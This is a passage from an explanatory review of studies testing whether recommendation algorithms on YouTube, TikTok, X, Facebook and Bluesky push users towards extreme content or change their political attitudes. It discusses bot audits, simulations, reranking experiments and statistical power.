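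Weighting did not fully correct for this. After weighting, 19 per cent of those who installed the extension had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33 per cent of everyone surveyed. Brown and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, and their participants were also disproportionately young, educated and Democratic. Epstein and colleagues set quotas for party, gender and ethnicity. Quotas can supply the right number of Republicans, but they cannot ensure that those who install an extension resemble those who refuse.

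*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to extensions that reorder feeds for experiments, recommends telling people what the software does not collect, such as private messages, because some will find an extension too invasive. People who install one may avoid sites they would be embarrassed for a researcher to see. *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (2024) lists both this and the lack of phone data as limitations of its own tracking tool.

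The lack of phone data is a serious problem for studying recommendations, and newer tools haven't necessarily solved it. *GESIS Surf* (2026), an open-source system for long-running panels, also relies on extensions for Chrome and Firefox. YouTube can link a person's phone and computer through their account, but the researcher sees only what the person does on the computer. Suppose someone watches far-right videos on their phone every evening and uses a laptop for work. If they click on a far-right video that YouTube recommends on the laptop, they may look in the extension's data like a newcomer following a recommendation to extreme content. The extension would also miss a real newcomer who followed such a recommendation on a phone.

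## Why do test accounts and viewing records disagree, and do counterfactual bots settle it?

Haroon and colleagues' bots accepted every YouTube recommendation and ended up with somewhat more partisan videos. But in the 2021 panel study and in Chen and colleagues' extension data, people who watched extreme videos mostly seemed to have gone looking for them. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it isn't the reason people watch that content.

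Test accounts and viewing records disagree partly because bots measure what a platform offers, while panels measure what people watch. A bot that clicks at random gives every video the same weight, so w = 1 in the odds formula w × p/q and its viewing matches the menu. If 17 per cent of the menu is far-right, so is 17 per cent of what the bot watches. If a person gives far-right videos a tenth of the weight of other videos, those videos would make up only about 2 per cent of that person's viewing (odds of 0.1 × 17/83). Horta Ribeiro, who had also led the comment study, built a simulation with Veselovsky and West to test whether this difference could explain the paradox.

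### A simulated platform with fixed tastes

The simulation has 600 users, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing, and 600 videos: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user has a fixed utility for each kind of video, which measures how much they value it. Centrist videos have some value to a wide range of users, but only the most right-wing users get much from far-right videos.

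The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar users have watched. At each step:

1. It finds the ten users whose viewing histories most resemble the current user's.
2. It scores each video by the share of those ten who watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches. If three of ten equally similar users watched a video, its score is 0.3.
3. It uses the scores to offer 20 videos that the user hasn't yet watched.
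4. The user picks one, which becomes part of the history.

Each user first makes about 60 choices, guided by their utilities, to give the recommender some data. The researchers then replace one user's history with a single video and let that user start again. In one version the user picks at random from the 20 videos, much as an audit bot might. In the other, the chance of picking a video is proportional to its utility.

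Users who picked at random got more and more far-left and far-right recommendations, wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 per cent at the first step to about 17 per cent at the twentieth. Far-right videos make up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue, so the share began roughly where a random draw would put it and ended moderately higher.

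For the users who followed their tastes, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues needed an estimate of what each would have watched with no recommender at all. They used the topic's relative utility:

relative utility = utility of all the topic's videos ÷ utility of all videos

If far-right videos supply a fifth of the total utility a user could get from the catalogue, the user would choose them a fifth of the time when picking freely from all 600 videos. The recommender amplifies far-right videos if they make up more than a fifth of what the user watches. On average, users watched less far-left and far-right content than its relative utility implied. Users who started with a centrist video were rarely offered far-left or far-right videos.

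So a single recommender can push random clickers towards the extremes without raising extreme viewing among people who choose for themselves. This result depends only on how many users value each topic, not on politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same might happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. They also suggest that people who can't satisfy a niche taste through recommendations turn to subscriptions and other websites, which would fit the panel data. This is conjecture, because the simulation includes neither subscriptions nor other websites.

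Horta Ribeiro and colleagues show that a simple model can produce both findings, which they compare to an existence proof, but they did not test the model with other settings. The more important limitation here is that the utilities never change. After watching 20 far-right videos, a simulated user wants the next one exactly as much as before. They mention models of changing preferences as a direction for other work, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) argues that static preferences are a strong assumption that often fails.

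Suppose the simulation were changed so that watching each far-right video made a user value the others a little more. Random clickers would ignore the new utilities, so they might well drift much as before. Most far-right viewing would still come from users who valued it highly. The altered model could therefore fit the audits and the panels about as well as the original, even though its recommender would be changing users' preferences.

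### Bots that copy a person first

Horta Ribeiro and West then worked with the team behind the 2021 panel study on an experiment that combined real viewing records with bots. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) took the records for *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* from a Nielsen panel of American desktop users covering October 2021 to December 2022, and ran the bots in early 2023.

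They cut the records into histories of 120 consecutive videos. For each history they used, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60, the bots separated:

- The control bot watched what the real person had watched next.
- The "up next" bot always took the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations.
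- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The experiment used 125 histories, 32 from people whose news viewing was almost all centrist and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Within the far-right group, the level of far-right viewing was relatively low in 35 histories, medium in 41 and high in 17. Far-right histories made up only 1.12 per cent of the full set from which these were drawn, so a study that relied on volunteers would have struggled to find enough of them. Because YouTube can give identical accounts different recommendations, the researchers repeated the runs an average of 2.6 times per history.

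They classified people using only their first 60 videos. This was a sensible precaution, because selecting people whose later viewing was extreme would have guaranteed a gap between the control bot and the others.

Every video got a partisan score based on its channel. The scores average zero, with a standard deviation (s.d.) of 0.08. Videos within one s.d. of zero count as centrist, and those more than two s.d. to the right (above 0.16) count as far-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then defined a user's preference as:

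preference = score of the control path − score of the algorithmic path

If this is positive, the real person watched more right-leaning videos than a bot that left the choice to YouTube. The researchers modelled the gap at each step t as:

gap = α + β₁t + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F

where C, R and F are the numbers of centrist, right and far-right videos among the first 60. The main estimates were:

| Rule the bot followed | Intercept (α) | Interval | α in s.d. | Added by each far-right video (β₄) |
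|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues read the positive intercepts as evidence that recommendations moderate what people watch. Strictly, an intercept is the predicted gap when every other term is zero, so it equals the average user's gap only if C, R and F measure departures from the average. The last column is easier to interpret, since it implies that someone with 20 more far-right videos in their first 60 would have an "up next" gap about 0.06 larger, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. The control bot and the others differed little for people with centrist histories.

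The estimate for β₁ was zero to three decimal places, so the gap did not change noticeably over the 60 videos. The results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left news, and when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right histories also subscribed to each person's three most visited channels.

### Moderate compared with what?

These results conflict less with Haroon and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two studies use different baselines. Suppose a person's own path scores 0.20 and the "up next" bot's path scores 0.12. YouTube is then a moderating influence compared with the person's own choices, but its videos lean 1.5 s.d. further right than those of a recommender that picks at random and averages zero. Haroon and colleagues compared bots with different training and found that YouTube gave each group more of what it had watched. YouTube can do that and still offer heavy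 partisans a milder selection than they would pick themselves.

A lower score might not mean more moderate politics, either. The scores cover all kinds of channels, so a bot that switched from far-right commentary to music could score closer to zero without watching any centrist news.

The more serious difficulty is that the control path doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. The people in the panel were using YouTube normally, so some of the 60 videos that the control bot copied may have been recommendations. Hosseinmardi acknowledged in an interview with Analytics at Wharton (2024) that only the platforms could create the conditions for observing how people behave without algorithmic influence, so the researchers looked instead at what people would experience if they had no preferences.

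Removing the preferences gives a different answer from removing the recommender. Imagine a sidebar of 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a person who always picks one of the three. All of that person's viewing is far-right, while only 10 per cent of the viewing is far-right for a bot that chooses at random. The method attributes the difference to preference, and the difference does depend on the person's taste. But if the sidebar had contained no far-right videos, the person might have watched something else. The viewing depended on both the person's taste and what the sidebar offered, so no subtraction can show how much each contributed.

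A positive gap on the "random sidebar" row suggests that w in the odds formula is above 1 for partisan videos among people who watch a lot of them. Chen and colleagues' data suggest the same, but neither result shows whether w used to be lower.

### Do bursts of far-right viewing set off the recommender?

In the 2021 panel study, a burst of far-right videos predicted more far-right viewing. This could be because the recommender overreacted to the burst or because people were already becoming more interested, and the study could not distinguish between the two.

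Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted the far-right videos among the last six that the bots copied before separating. As the count rose from two to four, the gap between the control bot and the rule-following bots grew for all three rules. The gap was positive in every case except the "up next" bot after two far-right videos, where it was indistinguishable from zero. So after a burst, the real people went on to watch more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations alone would have given them. The researchers concluded that bursts predict later viewing because they signal a change in preferences towards more extreme content.

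The first half of that conclusion is fairly well supported. If YouTube had responded to a burst by showing the account large numbers of far-right videos, the rule-following bots should have ended up watching them, and the gap should have shrunk.

The evidence for a change in preferences is much weaker. The burst regression included only the last six videos and did not adjust for the 54 before them. Someone who always spends half their time on far-right videos will have watched about three in any six, and will go on to watch far more of them than a bot that accepts recommendations. That person would fit the pattern even though their preferences had not changed.

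Even where preferences did change, the burst of viewing could have caused the change as well as signalled it. Four far-right videos in a row might leave a person wanting a fifth, and YouTube might have recommended the first. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, explains that economists have worked on a general version of this problem since James Heckman's research in 1981. When people keep making the same choice, earlier choices may be causing later ones, or a stable preference may be causing them all. Comparing a person with a bot does not separate these possibilities, because the bot has no preferences that earlier viewing could change.

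### How long does the recommender remember?

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy a far-right viewer and then switch to copying someone who watched mostly centrist and mainstream sources. They used 44 far-right histories and measured the "forgetting time", or how long the far-right viewing continued to affect the recommendations.

The bots watched 30 videos from the far-right viewer's history, then switched to the centrist's. After roughly 30 videos from the centrist's history, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist user, and after 30 to 40, they no longer included far-right videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90. When the bots had first watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history instead of 30, the sidebar changed just as quickly, but the homepage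 changed more slowly.

The sidebar result may reflect the current video more than YouTube's memory of earlier viewing. Sidebar recommendations appear next to whatever is playing, and Chandio and colleagues had inferred that YouTube gave great weight to the most recent video. A bot that plays centrist news will therefore get centrist suggestions partly because of the video it is playing. A better test of memory would be to have the bot open one far-right video after the switch, and compare its sidebar with that of a bot opening its first far-right video.

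Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran similar experiments on TikTok, probably in 2024 or early 2025. They created groups of accounts with identical viewing histories focused on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then had the accounts reject that topic for 200 videos. Some accounts skipped the videos, and others pressed "Not Interested". In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and under 5 per cent for accounts that pressed the button.

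Half the accounts then started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted it as a "relapse" when such an account got significantly more of the topic than a matching account that was still rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested".

The relapse may have happened because TikTok learned the old interest again, rather than because it had retained it all along. The experiment had no comparison with a new account taking up the topic for the first time, and TikTok learns quickly from those too. When new accounts searched for one topic and then watched every video about it, that topic made up 38 to 44.5 per cent of their next 200 videos.

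Forgetting times describe the platform's profile of a user, not the user's tastes. They still help in experiments that move two groups of people onto the same recommender, because they indicate how long the old profiles will keep affecting recommendations. On YouTube's homepage in early 2023, 90 videos were not always enough to end that effect. A real person would probably take longer than a bot, since anyone with some remaining interest might click on an occasional far-right suggestion and renew the profile.

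### Old viewing on a newer YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limitations. Their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, and nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system to test it. The panel covers desktop computers but not phones. Scoring each channel as a whole ignores differences between its videos. The bots also compressed several months of a person's viewing into two or three days, watching each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. A recommender that takes account of how long ago someone watched a video might respond differently at normal speed.

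They also acknowledge that the viewing records were older than the experiment, though they knew of no major change to YouTube in between. Even if the algorithm stayed the same, the delay could explain some of the gap. The control bots replayed videos that people had watched between October 2021 and December 2022, a period that includes the campaign for the US midterm elections. The other bots chose from what YouTube was recommending in early 2023, when partisan material may have been scarcer.

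Repeating the experiment on today's YouTube would help, but audits take a lot of work to repeat. Mosnar and colleagues spent roughly nine person-months replicating the TikTok audits.

### The copied history already contains past influence

If, as before, a person's real path scores 0.20 and the "up next" bot's path scores 0.12, the method attributes the difference of 0.08 to the person's preference. Two people, Anna and Ben, could both have these scores. Anna has had the same tastes for years. Ben used to watch videos that averaged 0.05, well within the centrist range, and would still be watching them if YouTube's recommendations had not gradually changed what he wanted.

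| | Score two years earlier | Score of the real path now | Score of the bot's path | Credited to preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

If Anna and Ben have watched the same videos recently, the bots that copy them will be identical and so will the results. YouTube's recommendations shifted Ben's preferences by 0.15 before the copying began, so the experiment would not detect that shift. It would correctly find that Ben strongly prefers partisan videos and that YouTube's recommendations are milder than his own choices.

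More histories would not solve this problem. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe the ratings that a platform observes as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender

They write that recovering the true ratings from the observed ones is "impossible without strong modeling assumptions", since any rating could have come from either source. Their method assumes, among other things, that the recommender's effects are too limited to dominate and that the true ratings are fixed. Those assumptions may be reasonable for film ratings over a short period, but they rule out what happened to Ben.

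Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that viewing reflects a mixture of preferences and platform design, which influence each other in a feedback loop. Yet they then describe recommendations as moderate relative to users' "exogenous preferences", meaning preferences that come from outside the system, and conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences. They assume that these preferences are exogenous and do not test this in their experiment.

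Morosini and colleagues avoid copied histories for much the same reason. They point out that any measure of someone's ideology based on past engagement partly reflects earlier recommendations. They fixed the personas for their bots on X before the bots saw any posts, so X could not have shaped the personas. But these bots lack the real users' histories that made the counterfactual bots worth building.

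Hosseinmardi and colleagues' reading has a reasonable defence. If YouTube's recommendations are milder than what heavy partisans choose, and no more extreme than what centrists choose, it is hard to see how they could have moved Ben from 0.05 to 0.20. At least for YouTube in early 2023, this counts against the simplest account of radicalisation, in which the recommender keeps offering videos a little more extreme than the user's present taste.

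But Ben could have started under an earlier version of the recommender. Recommendations that are mild on average can also include extreme videos. Ben might have been offered videos that averaged 0.05, picked the few that scored 0.20, and come to like such videos more each time. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this circularity, in which what people watch changes both their later recommendations and their tastes, whereas a bot's viewing changes only its recommendations.

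The counterfactual bots identify the effect of following recommendations from now on. Given a person's existing history, they show how partisan the next 60 videos would be if the person stopped choosing and accepted YouTube's suggestions by a fixed rule. The experiment doesn't show where that history came from or how those 60 videos would affect a real viewer's tastes.

Copying people's viewing histories much earlier would make the design more informative. Researchers could recruit people who had just started using YouTube, have bots watch the same first few dozen videos, and then let the bots follow recommendations while the people carried on as usual. If a bot that started from Ben's early history at 0.05 ended up near 0.20, the recommendations alone would have been enough to take it there. If the bot stayed at 0.05 while Ben moved to 0.20, the comparison would show that Ben's choices had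 made the difference, but not whether the videos he chose had changed his tastes.

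## Do opinions change when researchers slant or rerank recommendations?

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to vary the recommendations and then measure the people who receive them. If researchers assign the recommendations at random, both groups should contain about the same mix of Annas, whose partisan tastes are their own, and Bens, whose tastes an earlier recommender changed. The groups should also match on traits nobody has measured, such as an interest that began last week. Researchers can therefore attribute a later difference between the groups to the recommendations.

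Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If a hostile feed drives away the people it annoys most, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, so researchers check whether one group lost more people, or different kinds of people, than the other. Random assignment also shows only how a new difference in exposure affects people as they are now, not how Ben acquired his tastes.

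### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 American participants in total. The first, in June 2021, was about gun control. The other three were about the minimum wage; two started in April 2022 and the last in May 2024.

In the first three experiments, people answered questions about the policy and returned about a week later to watch videos, for 23 minutes on average. Each person started with an assigned video. The site then offered four real YouTube videos on the same subject, and the person picked one, repeating this until they had watched up to five videos. On the "balanced" version of the site, two of the four suggestions supported each side. On the "slanted" version, three of the four took the same side as the video the person had just watched. People took a second survey immediately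 afterwards.

The slant changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics on the balanced site, conservatives on the slanted site picked liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals picked them 6 points more often. Picking at random from the menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the menus alone could account for these differences.

Opinions barely moved. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most differences between the two versions were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same subject with people from a different survey company.

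CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from a laboratory involved in the research, reports limited effects on both viewing and opinions. That understates the change in the mix of videos people chose, though the change was small in absolute terms. Each person made at most four choices, so 12 percentage points is about half a video and 6 points is about a quarter. Replacing half a video about the minimum wage is unlikely to change many minds.

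Liu and colleagues argue that their surveys could have detected an effect, because the surveys did detect one from the starting video. They randomly assigned moderates a liberal or a conservative video to start with, and on the slanted site those who got the conservative one ended up with slightly more conservative opinions. But these two groups watched entirely different first videos, and on the slanted site the first video also affected which videos came next.

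The fourth experiment strengthened the treatment by showing its 1,032 participants a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. The videos either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although the side the videos took did affect moderates' opinions. This is better evidence against a rapid rabbit hole than the first three experiments provide, but it covers only one session and one topic.

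If slanted recommendations changed opinions quickly, 23 minutes might well have been long enough to show it. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments had found strong effects. Critics of YouTube, however, were mostly worried about months or years of viewing. An earlier version of the paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, mentions that the first two experiments included another survey about a week after the session. The researchers had not analysed it, because they had found no substantial effects immediately after the viewing, so they would have missed an effect that took a few days to appear.

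### Hostile posts moved up and down on X

A week-long experiment on people's real feeds did find a change. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X, recruited in July and August 2024. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

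Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other one. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and added flagged posts from other participants' feeds in the other. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed unchanged.

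| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

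About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably not many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Both day-after intervals extend almost to zero. The first implies a standard error of about 1 degree, so a true effect of 2 degrees would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and estimates that reach significance under those conditions tend to be too large. A 91 per cent cut and a 23 per cent increase also had effects of oddly similar size. The inserted posts agreed with the participant's politics, which may have strengthened their effect, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, and both ways of asking gave the same answer.

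Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change lasted beyond the following day. They compare it with about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. The comparison gives an idea of the change's size but could mislead, because the national trend has persisted for decades and this change may have vanished within a week.

### Months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, its extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly assigned to one of five new rankings. One ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds.

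Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (s.d., a measure of how widely people's scores spread). People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

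Months of altered feeds didn't move people much further than Piccardi and colleagues' seven days did, which is some evidence against effects that build up steadily week after week. However, the treatments were different. The extension in the longer experiment also worked only on computers, so participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues had told participants to use X only in a browser. The longer experiment's last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so it can't show whether the change outlasted them.

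### Rankings that reward engagement

The experiments so far compare feeds that researchers designed. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) instead let rankings develop from what participants did.

The researchers first studied 432 people in May and June 2025. Each person saw a randomly ordered list of ten news articles about the same event, labelled left, centre or right, and clicked on one. They then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Each place higher in the list made an article about 1.09 times as likely to be clicked, so the top article was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one (1.09⁹). About half of those on the far left and far right said they would like or share the article they chose, compared with 30 to 40 per cent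 of everyone else.

Another 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. A simple ranking gave an article one point per click and showed everyone the same order. The other ranking gave 101 points for a click followed by a like or share, and it used separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, so clicks in one group did not affect another group's list.

Under the simple ranking, centrist articles rose towards the top. Under the other ranking, the lists for left-wing and right-wing participants filled with articles from their own side, and these participants clicked on the extreme ones about 20 per cent more often. The researchers tested only the two combinations with people, so they can't tell from the experiment how much of this came from the separate lists and how much from the reward. In their simulations, the separate lists had more effect on polarisation.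 Their significance tests treated every click as independent, although many people used the same evolving list, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

The experiment shows how an optimising system can shift consumption towards extremes without changing anyone's preferences. Each participant made only one choice per topic. Those who clicked on more extreme articles later in the experiment were different people, choosing from lists that earlier participants' choices had rearranged. In the odds formula w × p/q, a better position in the list has much the same effect as a larger p. D'Ignazi and colleagues say they measured clicks, not opinions, so they can't tell whether the shift would lead to lasting changes of mind.

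Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a field experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

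### Why do the results differ?

| | What the researchers changed | Setting | Length | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Political side of suggested videos | Copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Policy opinions | Little or no change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Amount of hostile political content | Participants' X feeds | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | About 2 degrees |
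| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Feeds on three platforms | Months | Affective polarisation | 0.027 s.d. lower |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | How lists respond to clicks, likes and shares | News lists in a survey | One click per subject | Clicks | About 20% more on extreme articles from one's own side |

One explanation is that hostility matters more than political slant. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing the ideological mix of what people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This is plausible because a post calling Democrats traitors might make a viewer dislike them more than a calm video arguing against a higher minimum wage would.

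The choice of outcome could matter too, since someone can come to like a party less without changing their mind about any policy. The choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation, though, because Liu and colleagues also measured affective polarisation and found no clear effect of the algorithm. Their participants watched a handful of videos on an unfamiliar site, while the extension on X demoted an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day. Any of these differences might explain the results. Testing Quattrociocchi's explanation would require varying slant and hostility separately, on the same site and for the same length of time. Trials that switch a platform's own algorithm on or off have a similar problem, because they change many kinds of content at once.

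### What a null result can exclude

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there was no effect, or that the study was too small to detect it. Suppose two groups each contain n people, and we measure the outcome in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives:

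n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Average effect (s.d.) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Stray and colleagues were able to detect an effect of 0.027 s.d. with fewer than 10,000 people in total, partly because they had also surveyed people beforehand. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the figure in the table by (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.9, about 4,100 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.027 s.d.

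Liu and colleagues also adjusted for earlier answers, and calculated that their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the 95 per cent interval reached 0.04. They point out that this would equal 16 per cent of people moving one level to the right on every five-point question. It could also be 8 per cent moving two levels. So the experiment rules out a mass conversion but doesn't rule out a noticeable change in a minority of conservatives after one short session.

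### A few people who change a lot

Radicalisation might affect very few people. Suppose a recommender shifts 1 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is then 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. Adjusting for users' earlier answers, if these had a correlation of 0.9 with their later ones, would still leave about 30,000 people needed in each group. If only one user in a thousand shifted, a trial without this adjustment would need 15.7 million people in each group.

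Such a shift would matter a great deal on a large platform. Liu and colleagues say that more than 2.1 billion people log in to YouTube each month, and 1 per cent of that is 21 million. They acknowledge that their samples could not detect a small but highly susceptible group, and they had trouble recruiting even samples this size. Their gun control analysis included 1,650 people after exclusions. Chen and colleagues had found that 0.6 per cent of their participants did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and the same share of 1,650 would be about ten people.

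Besides using bigger samples, researchers could count how many people end up with extreme views instead of comparing averages. If 1 per cent of the control group and 2 per cent of the treated group crossed a threshold set in advance, about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. This works only if the people who shift cross the threshold, and a shift of one standard deviation won't carry someone from the centre to the extreme.

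Researchers could also recruit people who are more likely to be susceptible. If one in five of them shifted by a full standard deviation, the average shift would be 0.2 s.d., and 390 people per group would be enough to detect it. But researchers would have to identify these people beforehand and persuade them to take part, and Chen and colleagues' most resentful group was also the least willing to install an extension. Some videos might also harm participants, so Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. The null results therefore come from experiments on safer subjects than the ones that most worry people about YouTube.

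### Did people want different content afterwards?

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to what people want to see. Someone who grows angrier at the other party may want to see more posts attacking it, or may be sick of politics and want fewer.

Liu and colleagues did collect data from something close to a test menu. On the balanced site, every menu contained two videos from each side, so p/q was always 1 and people's choices depended on w. Moderates who started with a conservative video later picked liberal videos about as often as moderates who started with a liberal one, so one video apparently didn't change which side they wanted to hear from.

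This was a weak test, though. The groups were small, with perhaps 140 to 230 moderates in each if the researchers divided them evenly, and the menus offered different videos depending on what people had watched before. Participants also couldn't always tell which side a video was on, so they couldn't always choose the side they preferred. In a separate test, people judged a video's side from the suggestions better than chance, but had particular trouble identifying liberal gun control videos.

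The field experiments measured behaviour mostly while the groups had different feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people liked or reposted what they saw, or on how long they spent on X. The Bluesky users' liking and sharing did not change either, which suggests that eight weeks of extra outrage did not make them much more active. Neither result shows whether people's choices would have differed if both groups had been offered the same posts.

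Researchers could test this directly with an extension that reranks feeds. At the end of the experiment, they could show both groups the same mixture of hostile and ordinary posts for a day and compare which ones each group opened or liked. Stray and colleagues' existing data could provide a rougher answer. Their extension recorded 196 million items that participants saw over the six months and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. Researchers could use these records to estimate w for hostile posts in each group and see whether the estimates diverged over time, although the two groups' hostile posts may not have been equally appealing.

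## Why did switching a feed algorithm on change opinions when switching it off did not?

Researchers designed the altered feeds in most of those experiments, but two large trials compared a platform's own algorithm with a chronological feed. Their results seem to conflict. Taking Facebook and Instagram users off the algorithm in 2020 had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In 2023, putting X users on the algorithm moved their opinions on several issues to the right, but taking other users off it didn't move theirs back.

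### Three months without Facebook's algorithm

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part in research by academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers randomly assigned more than 20,000 people on each platform to keep the usual feed or get a chronological one. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, through the US presidential election.

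People used the chronological feed less. Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that participants who kept the algorithm spent 73 per cent more time a day on the platform than the average US user. Those switched to the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less time than the group that kept the algorithm.

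The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The feed contained more political content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

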